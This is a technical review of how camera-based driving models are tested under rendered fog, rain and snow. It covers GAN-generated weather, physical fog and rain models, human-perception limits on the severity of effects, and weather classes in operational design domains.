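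Weather matters most for speed. A car can hold a bend of radius R at speed v only while v²/R ≤ μg, where μ is the tyres' grip on the road. Dry asphalt gives a μ of about 0.8 and packed snow about 0.2, which halves the maximum speed on the same bend, for example from 143 km/h to 71 km/h. DeepRoad does not test speed, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Its snowy frames are generated from a drive in sunshine, so successive frames still show the car moving at the speed it was driven in the sun. A model that takes the snowy bend as it took the dry one passes the test, even if a real car at that speed would slide off the road.

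The test can also report false failures. Drivers on a snowy road often follow the wheel tracks of earlier cars, which may not run along the middle of the lane, so a model that did the same might violate the relation while driving sensibly. Heavy snow may also completely hide the lane markings, as Zhang and colleagues note when they argue for a validator. The right response is then to slow down or hand back control, and comparing two steering angles can't detect either. A later team that redraws the surroundings inside a simulator left out rain and snow.

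Stocco and Calzana object to judging individual steering angles at all. They give the example of a sharp bend where a model might choose one angle at 60 mph and half that angle at 30. They propose counting only failures of the whole car, such as leaving the road or hitting something, but this requires a simulator.

The assumption is much weaker for braking than for steering. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan et al., 2021) suggests a simple relation in which the decision to brake should be the same in the original and generated scenes. But braking distance, v²/(2μg), depends on the friction coefficient μ. From 90 km/h, it is about 40 metres on dry asphalt and 160 metres on packed snow. If a lorry is standing 120 metres ahead, a car on the dry road can still wait, whereas a car on snow should already have braked, so a system that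 gets both decisions right violates the relation.

### Later generators of weather

DeepRoad generates one snowy version of each frame and does not search for versions that cause failures. Later tools search for the weather that causes the largest errors. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) trained a generator to add fog that also pushes the steering prediction away from the correct angle. The average shift was nearly 1 radian, about 60 degrees. Because the fog was optimised to mislead the model, this figure does not show how the model would perform in natural fog.

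Li and colleagues built TACTIC on MUNIT, a successor to UNIT that splits an image into content, such as the shape of the road, and style, such as the darkness of the clouds or the amount of rain. MUNIT can combine one content with many styles. TACTIC searches for styles that change the steering most and produce unusual activity inside the model. It starts from a random style, repeatedly alters it, keeps the better version each time, and stops after 100 attempts without improvement. Finding one such style took about 15 hours.

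For comparison, Li and colleagues retrained DeepRoad on their own YouTube material for five kinds of light and weather. They applied it to the 5,614 frames of the Udacity test set, so the total number of frames is known in this case. The driving model was a version of DAVE-2. The TACTIC figures are averages for one style, rounded to whole frames.

| Generated condition | DeepRoad, over 10° | DeepRoad, over 20° | TACTIC, over 10° | TACTIC, over 20° |
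|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 355 | 40 | 709 | 42 |
| Rain | 487 | 20 | 3,036 | 1,443 |
| Snow by day | 1,250 | 90 | 3,708 | 821 |
| Night | 613 | 114 | 4,885 | 3,898 |
| Snow by night | 3,189 | 1,996 | 5,041 | 4,418 |

The sunshine results can serve as a control, although Li and colleagues do not use them as one. DeepRoad's sunshine caused violations over 10 degrees on 6.3% of the frames, and its rain on 8.7%. At 20 degrees, sunshine caused twice as many violations as rain. Bright sun can cause errors too, but many of the violations probably come from the redrawing itself, which slightly alters textures and colours whatever weather the generator is supposed to add. The original DeepRoad experiment had no such control, so some of its rain and snow failures may have the same origin. Daytime snow and darkness caused violations at much higher rates than sunshine, so they are better evidence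 of a real sensitivity to those conditions.

TACTIC's totals depend heavily on the search. Li and colleagues also drew four rainy styles at random and applied each to every frame, which gave 22,456 images. The model's angle shifted by more than 10 degrees on 6.6% of these, compared with 43.6% for four styles found by the search. The random rate is closer to an estimate of how the model performs in typical generated rain, while the searched rate shows how badly it can perform, provided that the worst styles still look like rain and don't alter the road.

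Li and colleagues tested only the first of these conditions. They showed 34 people (22 students and 12 from industry) 80 pairs of images, each with one generated and one real image. Participants could not tell the generated image from the real one in 44% of the pairs for TACTIC and 41% for DeepRoad. For DeepTest, they found the real image more realistic in 94% of the pairs. They were also asked which weather or time of day each generated image showed, and the two GAN tools again did better than DeepTest. This is good evidence that GAN weather looks more like a photograph than an overlay does. But the participants never saw a generated image beside its source frame, and they were not asked whether the road still curved the same way.

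*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) applies GANs to simulated scenes. A simulator stores the road's geometry as data, so the correct answer for a scene does not have to be inferred from a photograph.

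## Fog and rain computed from physical models

A generator trained on footage of bad weather has no setting for the severity of the weather, and it may move the road. A physical model of fog solves both problems. It mixes each pixel's colour with the fog's colour in proportions that depend on the distance to whatever the pixel shows, so the road cannot move. Testers set the fog's strength as a visibility in metres, which they can compare with a weather report or a design domain. But the model needs the distance to every point in the scene, and it omits any weather effect it has no term for.

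### The fog formula

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to street photographs with the standard optical model for daytime fog, known as Koschmieder's law:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

J is the colour of a pixel in the clear image and I is its colour in the foggy one. A, the atmospheric light, is the colour of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and d is the object's distance. The attenuation coefficient β sets how thick the fog is.

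Meteorologists define visibility, V, as the distance at which t falls to 5%. Solving exp(−β·V) = 0.05 gives V = 2.996/β, or about 3/β. Fog by definition reduces visibility to less than a kilometre, so its β is at least 0.003 per metre.

Subtracting A from both sides of the formula gives I − A = (J − A)·t, so an object's contrast with the fog shrinks by exactly the factor t. Take a visibility of 100 metres, which means β = 0.03, and a dark car with a brightness of 40 against fog with a brightness of 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

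| Distance of the car | t | Brightness of the car | Contrast with the fog | Contrast under a uniform overlay with t = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.55 | 112 | 88 | 88 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 164 | 36 | 88 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 192 | 8 | 88 |

A uniform fog overlay reduces a car's contrast by the same amount at 100 metres as at 20. DeepTest's fog also ignored distance.

### Foggy Cityscapes

Sakaridis and colleagues applied the formula to Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, and named the result Foggy Cityscapes. The original cameras worked in pairs, so software can estimate distances from the small differences between the left and right images. These estimates contain severe errors and large holes, which Sakaridis and colleagues repaired in four steps:

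- They discarded the distance of any pixel whose colour differed too much between the two images, a sign that the software had matched the wrong points.
- They divided the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to the distances in each patch that had enough reliable ones.
- They gave each remaining patch the surface of another patch that was close to it and similar in colour.
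- They smoothed t while respecting the outlines in the photograph, so that the fog of a distant background does not spill over the edge of a nearby car.

Most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky, with sharp shadows and high contrast, and fog computed for such scenes does not look much like real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only images with an overcast sky. They also required that the pixel from which the software took the value of A showed sky, since the software sometimes picked something else. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images (16%) met both conditions. They added fog to another 20,000 images with rougher labels without applying this filter. Every scene exists in five versions, with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres.

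Testers of steering models rarely have this choice. A filter for overcast skies would probably remove most of the sunny Udacity frames.

The foggy images inherit the labels of the clear ones, which is correct only while the labelled objects remain visible. With a visibility of 50 metres, the dark car in the example differs from the fog by only 0.4 of a brightness level when it is 100 metres away. Image files store brightness as whole numbers, so the car disappears but its label remains. A model that reports no car there is marked wrong, even though the image shows none. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) likewise keeps the original boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists at visibilities down to 50 metres. Some of the measured accuracy loss in thick rendered fog therefore comes from false failure reports. Because the formula gives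 t for every object, a tester can require unchanged detections only for objects whose t is above a chosen value.

### Errors in distance, light and density

Most collections of driving images lack paired cameras, so testers have to estimate distances from single photographs. Mohamed and Huang's tool, Clear2Fog, does this with a network called Depth Pro. On a standard benchmark, Depth Pro placed 81% of pixels within 25% of their true distance. A competing method that fills in the gaps between laser measurements placed 97% within that range, but it put the sky, where the lasers had nothing to measure, 40 to 50 metres away. The sky then stayed too clear while the street below it turned grey. Mohamed and Huang chose Depth Pro for its more plausible skies. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, if the network places a car at 62.5 metres when it is 50 metres away, the car gets t = 0.15 instead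 of 0.22 and loses about a third of its remaining contrast. On video, the estimates may also vary from frame to frame and make the fog flicker, which matters for steering models that look for motion.

The fog's colour, A, must also be estimated. If software takes A from a clear sky, the fog turns blue. Real fog is nearly neutral because its droplets scatter all visible colours about equally, and Mohamed and Huang confirmed the neutral colour by averaging more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. They therefore made A a neutral grey and restricted its brightness to the range in those photographs. Neither method changes the light that already fell on the scene, so a sunlit street keeps its shadows. The formula also assumes the same A everywhere, which generally holds only in daytime, because at night street lamps and headlights each light the fog around them.

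A single β for the whole scene means the fog is treated as uniform, but real fog can be patchy. Sakaridis and colleagues call this assumption strong but consider the images good stand-ins for real fog as long as the transmission is accurate. They also point out that the formula describes light, while cameras store values already altered by gamma correction. The image collections they used do not record the gamma value. They raise this as a problem for removing fog from images, but it also affects adding fog.

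### Does better-looking fog make a better test?

Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people 20 pairs of foggy images and asked which image in each pair looked more realistic. One image came from Clear2Fog and the other from Multifog KITTI, an older set based on the same formula and matched for visibility. Participants preferred Clear2Fog in 93% of the 440 judgements. This advantage disappeared when Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on one kind of fog or the other, trained them further on real fog, and tested them on other real foggy images. Both kinds of synthetic fog used distances from Depth Pro, so the comparison isolated the effect of how each handled light. On a scale where 1 is perfect, detectors trained first on Clear2Fog's mixed densities scored 0.272 and those trained first on the older fog scored 0.279, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

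When the training data included no real fog, neither kind of rendered fog improved detection in real fog. A detector trained on clear images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large set of driving recordings, scored 0.065 on 1,140 photographs of real fog. Detectors trained on fogged versions of the same images scored 0.063 and 0.059, far below the 0.32 they reached on rendered fog. But the real photographs came from another camera in another region, so the gap can't be attributed to the fog alone.

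Sakaridis and colleagues had a better result when they further trained a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, on 498 of their foggy images. Its score on 101 photographs of real fog rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. Versions with cruder distances gained less, reaching 36.2% without the repair and 36.8% without the final smoothing. The gains depended on the training schedule: with a constant learning rate, even the model trained on the best fog scored 34.4%, slightly below its original score. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, used 25,000 computer-generated foggy scenes instead of adding fog to photographs. They report better results on real fog around Zurich than earlier approaches, and further gains from combining the two kinds of data.

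Training results show that a model can learn something useful from rendered fog. A tester needs to know whether a failure in rendered fog would also occur in real fog of the same density, and training results are indirect evidence of that.

### Rain, drop by drop

Rain produces both a haze that obscures distant objects and drops that are individually visible in camera images. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) compute both effects from a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour, extending their method from *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019).

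Most drops are too far away to cover even one pixel. Tremblay and colleagues calculated that in rain of 50 mm an hour, only 1.24% of the drops would do so for a stationary camera of the kind used in KITTI, a well-known set of driving recordings. They treat the rest as a kind of fog, in which the light that gets through falls with distance:

t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

R is the rainfall rate, and the formula gives sensible values when d is in kilometres. At 100 mm an hour, half the light from a car 100 metres away gets through, as it would in fog with a visibility of about 440 metres. This rate is much heavier than a typical autumn shower, which is how the paper describes it.

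A particle simulator models drops larger than 1 mm, using sizes and speeds from measurements of real rain. Larger drops fall faster, at about 4 metres per second for a 1 mm drop and nearly 9 for a 4 mm drop. The simulator uses the speeds of the drops and the car to compute where each drop starts and ends while the shutter is open. During a 5-millisecond exposure, a 2 mm drop falls about 3 centimetres and leaves a short streak. The software picks a matching streak from a database of drop images, then stretches and rotates it to fit the path.

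A streak's brightness depends on the light around the drop. A drop acts as a wide-angle lens with a field of view of about 165 degrees, so it gathers light from far more of the scene than lies directly behind it. The software estimates this light from the photograph and gives each streak its average colour. Streaks therefore show up against dark trees and almost vanish against a bright sky, as they do in real photographs. The software then blurs streaks that would be out of focus and restores the picture's original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would. For rain falling at 100 mm an hour, the whole process takes about two minutes per image on one processor core.

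The method leaves the road dry and the sky blue. For a hybrid version, Tremblay and colleagues first passed each image through CycleGAN, an image-translation network like DeepRoad's UNIT, and then added the computed veil and streaks. CycleGAN had learned from real clear and rainy driving images, so it adds wet surfaces and gloomy light, but the hybrid no longer guarantees that nothing in the scene moves. In one example, the middle of the street shows the reflection of a nonexistent pole.

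### What viewers and models made of the rain

Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate how realistic the rain looked in 42 images, six from each of seven sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings were as follows:

| Source of the rain | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.77 |
| CycleGAN alone | 0.68 |
| CycleGAN with computed rain | 0.52 |
| Computed rain alone | 0.44 |
| Three earlier methods | 0.30, 0.23 and 0.08 |

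The images that relied least on physics came closest to real photographs. A follow-up with 52 of the participants explains why. In real photographs, people judged the rain mainly by falling drops and wet surfaces. CycleGAN conveyed the wetness but not the falling rain, while the computed rain conveyed the falling rain but not the wetness. Tremblay and colleagues still recommend the hybrid for benchmarks because it lets a tester set the rainfall, which CycleGAN alone does not.

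Computed rain lowered the accuracy of every model tested. At 200 mm an hour, six detectors of cars and pedestrians lost at least 12% of their clear-weather score, and three of them lost 25% to 30%. Segmentation models lost more, almost 60% in strong rain. The ranking of the models also changed. ESPNet was among the best three of six in clear weather, but it lost 85% of its score in the heaviest rain and came last.

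### Water on the lens, spray and noise

The real rain images that Tremblay and colleagues used come from nuScenes, another large set of driving recordings. No falling rain is visible in them, but they are dark and gloomy, with blurred drops on the lens. YOLOv2, a detector trained in clear weather, was roughly half as accurate on these images as on clear-weather ones. The paper gives two pairs of figures for this comparison, a fall from 32.5% to 16.3% and one from 24.7% to 11.1%. The loss of accuracy therefore came from effects that computed streaks do not include, or from differences between the streets in the two sets. CycleGAN learned from the same rain images and could not separate the drops from the scene, so it blurred the whole picture.

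The renderers cover the effects of bad weather on a camera unevenly:

| Effect | Fog formula | Computed rain | Computed rain with CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading with distance | yes | yes | yes |
| Falling drops | no | yes | yes |
| Wet road and reflections | no | no | yes, sometimes misplaced |
| Drops on the lens or windscreen | no | no | only as general blur |
| Spray from other vehicles | no | no | no |
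| Automatic exposure | no | average brightness only | average brightness only |
| Added sensor noise | no | no | no |

Some research deals specifically with raindrops on glass. *Raindrops on Windshield* (Soboleva and Shipitko, 2021) provides 8,190 images, with raindrops outlined in 3,390 of them, and a method for drawing artificial drops on other images. *Rainy screens* (2020) describes an earlier device that captures real pairs of wet and dry images. A chamber with two compartments sits in front of two closely spaced cameras, and a spray wets one compartment while the other stays dry. This is close to an ideal metamorphic test because both images show the same scene at the same moment and the water is real.

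A less obvious omission is the noise a camera adds when it records the image, after the light has passed through the fog. The formula multiplies the finished photograph by t, including the noise already in it. In a distant part of the picture where t = 0.22, the noise falls to about a fifth of its original strength, so that part is smoother than it would be in a real foggy image. In dim light, a real camera also lengthens its exposure or amplifies its signal, which adds blur or noise. These effects can matter, since SegFormer scored low on images with scattered bright and dark pixels.

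Rule-based image libraries omit more than physical models do. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* that these libraries cannot reproduce reflections on wet surfaces or realistic scattering in fog.

Fog weakens the signal of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, more than it weakens a camera's, because the pulse crosses the fog twice. At a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away returns only exp(−2 · 0.03 · 50), or 5%, of its normal lidar signal, whereas a camera still receives 22% of the object's light. The droplets also reflect part of the pulse. For each measured point, the method that Clear2Fog uses compares this reflection with the object's weakened signal. If the reflection is stronger, the method moves the point closer to the sensor, which creates a phantom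 object. Otherwise it only weakens the point. *FogDrive* (2026) adds fog of three densities to camera and lidar data from the CARLA driving simulator but deliberately leaves radar unchanged, and it says that results need checking against real measurements. *Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations* covers spray, using 13,162 lidar frames recorded at about 89 km/h on rainy motorways, with another vehicle throwing up water in the next lane. Each particle in its simulation represents a lidar detection, because simulating every drop would take too long.

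### Does rendered weather predict real failures?

The largest direct comparison of synthetic and real conditions uses simple effects rather than physical models. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) scored many segmentation models trained on clear Cityscapes images, first on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial effects at medium strength and then on ACDC, a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They calculated the correlation between the two scores across the models. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

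| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic effects are a reliable stand-in for real conditions, at least for comparing models. This is hard to accept for fog, where the correlation of 0.349 means that scores in artificial fog explain only 12% of the variance between models in real fog. The artificial fog does not use distances, so the result is further evidence against overlays but little evidence about the scattering formula. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a companion benchmark, finds the same pattern but uses the same two sets of images, so it isn't independent confirmation.

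The good results are also hard to interpret. Artificial snow looks unlike real snow to a person but has the highest correlation, and artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does. One explanation is that better models do better on all kinds of degraded images, whatever the effect resembles. The study cannot rule this out because it compares scores rather than drops in score from clear weather.

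Even a perfect correlation between scores in real and artificial fog would not validate a metamorphic test. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 in real fog and 30, 25 and 20 in artificial fog. The correlation is 1 and the models rank in the same order, but every score in artificial fog is half the real one, so a test with a fixed tolerance would report far too many failures. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same frames in both kinds of fog.

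Tremblay and colleagues' results for YOLOv2 illustrate the problem of calibration. The detector scored about 33% to 35% in clear weather, depending on the images, and 16.3% in real rain. In computed rain at 200 mm an hour it scored 20.4%, so the streaks and veil alone lowered its score less than real rain did, even in a simulated cloudburst. In hybrid rain at only 100 mm an hour it scored 7.5%, far below its score in real rain. Nobody measured the rainfall rate when the real images were recorded, so we can't tell which simulated rate should have matched. Retraining on computed or hybrid rain raised the score in real rain to about 19.7%, which Tremblay and colleagues call a modest improvement.

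More recent work on rain also simulates wet surfaces. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) tests three segmentation models on rain from its generator, CascadeRS, on real rain from ACDC, and on clear Cityscapes images. On two earlier kinds of synthetic rain, the models generally stayed closer to their clear-weather scores, so a model could pass a test on such rain and still do badly on a real wet road. However, ACDC and Cityscapes show different streets, which makes the comparison less certain.

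*Impact of Environmental Conditions on YOLOv8-Based Traffic Sign Detection* compares simulated rain, added to clear recordings, with real rain recorded on the same stretch of road with the same camera and the same list of traffic signs. Both kinds of rain substantially lowered the study's detection measure. The real rain was recorded in a separate session, so light and traffic could still differ.

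The closest agreement between computed and physical fog comes from a laboratory. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, tested a pedestrian detector in artificial fog inside a chamber in France and in a computer simulation of that chamber, and the results differed by less than 10%. In such a chamber, operators can measure the visibility and know where every object stands, so they have the inputs to the fog formula that are missing on the road. But the building is only 30 metres long, according to *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, which used the same chamber. At a visibility of 100 metres, an object 30 metres away still keeps 41% of its contrast. The agreement therefore covers pedestrians close to the camera, and doesn't show how well computed fog reproduces the far end of a motorway bend,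 where fog affects steering most.

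## Limits on severity from human vision and the design domain

A tester can use the fog formula to set the visibility in an image to 400 metres or to 40, but the formula has no built-in limit. Past some point, the fog hides so much that the steering that was right for the original image is no longer right, and further tests add false failure reports. Testers can set the limit by measuring how much an image can change before people stop recognising what it shows, or take it from the operational design domain, which states the weather the system was built for.

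### A requirement based on what people see

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues objected that researchers demanded robustness against "small" image changes without defining "small". They proposed that a requirement should specify a transformation, the range of its settings, and how each output should behave over that range. For example, if the transformation moves a car to the left, a detector should still report a car of the same size, but the reported position should shift left by the same distance.

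To find the range, software adds more and more noise to an image until an oracle indicates that a person would notice. The oracle in the paper was VSNR, a formula based on research into human vision that predicts whether the difference between two images is visible. For one street photograph, the limit was a noise variance of 0.067. At a variance of 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original. Both changes violate the relation, although the missed car was an error on the clean image.

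The noise variance limit of 0.067 is hard to believe. The paper does not give the brightness scale, but on the usual one from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this variance means a standard deviation of 0.26. Noise that strong would look like heavy grain to almost anyone. No one looked at the images to check, so the accuracy of the "human" limit depended entirely on the formula. YOLOv4's mistakes came at much weaker noise and don't depend on this limit.

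### Measuring how much an image has changed

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, ran the experiments with people that the earlier proposal lacked. They first needed a common measure of severity, because a transformation's setting does not reliably predict its effect. Adding brightness to a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, but adding the same amount to a bright photograph can make the car harder to see.

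Their measure, Δv, compares the altered image with the original:

Δv = 1 − VIF, or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. A VIF of 1 means no loss, so Δv runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for total loss. VIF suits changes that weaken detail or add noise. Computed fog is such a change because it reduces contrast, but snow from a generator that redraws the whole scene is not.

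Hu and colleagues chose their transformations by comparing 50 effects from two image libraries with a checklist of computer vision hazards. They kept the 45 that matched a hazard, then the 31 of those whose strength can vary continuously, and finally one for each hazard. That left eight, none of which was fog or rain.

### Where people start to fail

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant answered "car" or "not car". For each transformation, five people judged each image in 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs, which gave 80,000 answers in total. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. A smaller experiment used the tiny, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10.

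They grouped the pairs into intervals of Δv and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find the Δv at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals, and set that value as the limit for the transformation. A separate limit marks the point where people's answers on altered images start to match the answers on the originals less often than they do after the slightest changes.

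| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answers | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shifted colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
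| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

People tolerate a lot of blur but much less colour jitter, so a single limit on Δv for all effects would be wrong. The limits also depend on the kind of image. On the small CIFAR-10 images, all four accuracy limits are lower, but the same-answers limit is slightly higher for brightness and much higher for contrast. Hu and colleagues accept that a limit holds only for one task, one kind of image and one transformation. A team testing a steering model in fog would have to run its own experiment, asking people which way the road bends rather than whether there is a car.

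To check whether the limits depend on the particular photographs, they recalculated the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no significant difference from the full set. This is mild evidence, because the full set contains both subsets. A new sample of photographs would have been a stricter test.

### Thirteen models inside the human range

Each limit becomes a requirement on a model. Over the range that people tolerate, the model must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. For the other limit, it must keep its answers as often as it does after the slightest changes to the images. The second requirement is a metamorphic relation, since it needs no labels, but it applies to a whole set of images, so a single changed answer doesn't violate it.

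Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, they fell short on accuracy by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. RLAT was the most accurate of seven models on an existing benchmark of compressed images, but over the full human range its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 94.4% and it ranked fifth. Another model ranked second for accuracy on compressed images but last of the seven on the same-answers requirement, because it changed its answer on 6% of the images.

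On ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, and the result depends heavily on the pass criterion. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, scored 0.45 points lower on noisy images than on clean ones, with a standard error of 0.61 points, so the data are consistent with no drop. To pass, the upper end of the confidence interval for the drop had to be zero or less. With that standard error, ResNet50 would have had to score about one point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible because it already scored 99.5% on clean images.

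The burden of proof also differs, because people count as unaffected until a test proves a drop, whereas a model counts as affected until a test proves there is none. A fairer comparison would allow both the same small drop, such as one point. Every ImageNet model's measured drop in accuracy would then be within the allowance, but most of the CIFAR-10 results would still be failures.

Hu and colleagues also don't say how many of the test images showed cars. If only a small share did, a model could miss many of them and still score 99%.

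### Are people the right yardstick?

The participants in these experiments looked at recorded images, so they had lost whatever the camera had lost. This matters because a camera may lose detail in glare that a driver's eye would keep, or pick up faint contrasts that a driver would miss. If a person can recognise a car in an image, the image contains the information needed to do so. Software may also find a car that no person can see, so the human limit is the least one should expect of a model.

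The argument covers only cameras that record visible light. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification from the British national standards body, states that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use the wavelengths people see. Lidar, for example, can fail to detect an object in fog that a driver can still see through.

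People also tire and guess. Hu and colleagues handed out images in batches of 20 and excluded participants who failed qualification tests or attention checks, but some guessing surely remained. If a fraction g of the answers are coin tosses, a true accuracy a is measured as (1 − g)·a + g/2. With g = 20%, a real fall from 95% to 85% is measured as a fall from 86% to 78%. The smaller fall is harder to detect, so the estimated limit is too high. Tests near it will then include images that people could not reliably recognise. A small study has the same bias, because it needs a larger drop to reach statistical significance.

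The short exposure time probably has the opposite effect and narrows the range. A driver watches a road for seconds and sees things move, whereas 200 milliseconds allows one glance at a still image. People given longer would probably tolerate stronger effects.

### Weather classes in the design-domain standards

A limit from the design domain needs no experiment, because the maker writes it down. The international standard for doing so is ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, whose first edition appeared in August 2023. It grew partly out of the BSI specification, PAS 1883. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the current edition of PAS 1883 is a guide to applying the ISO standard and no longer contains the material that the standard replaced. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 set out the weather measures as follows:

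| Condition | Measure | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | millimetres per hour | light below 2.5, moderate 2.5–7.6, heavy 7.6–50, violent 50–100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | visibility, where snow alone reduces it | light above 1 km, moderate 0.5–1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog and mist | meteorological optical range in metres | none |
| Light | illuminance in lux | day above 2,000, night below 1, low ambient light in between |

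Makers may choose other rain classes. The visibility V in the fog formula is the meteorological optical range, so a renderer that takes V as input already uses the standard's unit.

BSI requires a rainfall figure to be given with its averaging period and area, because rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres. Suppose it rains at 40 mm an hour for ten minutes and at 4 mm an hour for the next fifty. The average over the hour is 10 mm an hour. An image of the heavier rain, rendered at 40 mm an hour, is inside a domain limited to 10 mm an hour averaged over an hour, but outside one with the same limit averaged over a minute.

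The 2020 edition includes the design domain for a real trial of the Capri project's vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allows rain up to 10 mm an hour, light and moderate snow, and driving by day or night. Most of the heavy rain that Tremblay and colleagues rendered, which included rain at 200 mm an hour, would be far outside it. The Capri domain gives no visibility limit for fog, so a tester could not use it to decide which foggy images are fair.

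### Why "severity 3" has no visibility

Image libraries usually offer each effect at five numbered strengths. In ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered photographs, the numbers stand for preset software settings. Hu and colleagues compared these presets with the human limits and found that those for brightness went beyond what people tolerate, while those for noise, blur and frost stayed below it. Severity 5 can therefore be unfair for one effect and lenient for another. Lambertenghi and colleagues set the top of each scale by eye, which removes the unfair images but still doesn't give the steps a physical unit.

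The obstacle to converting such a level into metres is distance. Suppose a uniform overlay reduces all contrast to 55% of its original value. In real fog, contrast falls to t = exp(−3d/V) at distance d, so the visibility that would produce the same loss is

V = 3d / ln(1/t)

With t = 0.55, this gives a visibility of about 100 metres for a car 20 metres away, 250 metres for one at 50 metres, and 500 metres for one at 100 metres. The same image therefore corresponds to a different fog density at each distance. A tester who cares only about lane markings about 20 metres ahead could treat the overlay as fog with a visibility of 100 metres, but that figure would be wrong for objects at other distances.

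The rainfall rate can't be recovered from drawn rain, because the streaks also depend on the camera and the car's speed. Δv has no physical unit either, so a value of 0.84 for frost does not correspond to any thickness of ice. A team could instead compute fog at a series of visibilities, show the images to people, and record the visibility at which they begin to fail. The human limit would then be in metres and could be compared directly with the design domain.

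### Fog tests at 400, 200, 150 and 75 metres

Suppose a maker designs a lane-keeping system for visibilities of 150 metres or more. Since β is about 3/V, the limit is β ≤ 0.02 per metre. A tester renders the same scene at four visibilities:

| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 50 m | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 0.0075 | 69% | normal driving |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 47% | normal driving |
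| 150 m | 0.02 | 37% | normal driving |
| 75 m | 0.04 | 14% | notice that the domain has ended |

For the first three images, the usual relation applies, and the steering angle should stay within ε of the angle on the clear image. At 75 metres, the system should instead ask the driver to take over, switch to a more limited mode, or bring the car to a safe stop. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft that preceded the published standard, gives these as the responses to leaving the design domain. A tester who kept the steering relation would fail a car that correctly slowed down and pulled over, and pass one that steered steadily on at full speed.

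Normal driving also involves more than steering. BSI gives the example of a vehicle allowed to drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. A relation requiring the same speed in both conditions would be wrong for this vehicle even within its design domain.

The expected behaviour changes abruptly at 150 metres, but no vehicle can measure visibility exactly. If its estimate is 10% too low, it will judge a true 150 metres to be 135 and ask the driver to take over, which is a nuisance rather than a danger. The tester should therefore set a band around the limit, perhaps from 135 to 165 metres, in which either response passes. Near the limit, a sequence of images is more useful than a single one, because under the 2022 draft the system should forecast the end of its domain with time to spare. For example, if a car at 90 km/h enters a fog bank in which visibility falls evenly from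 400 to 75 metres over half a kilometre, it crosses the 150-metre limit after about 15 seconds. If the driver needs 10 seconds to take over, the system has to make the request within about 5 seconds, while visibility is still more than 300 metres.

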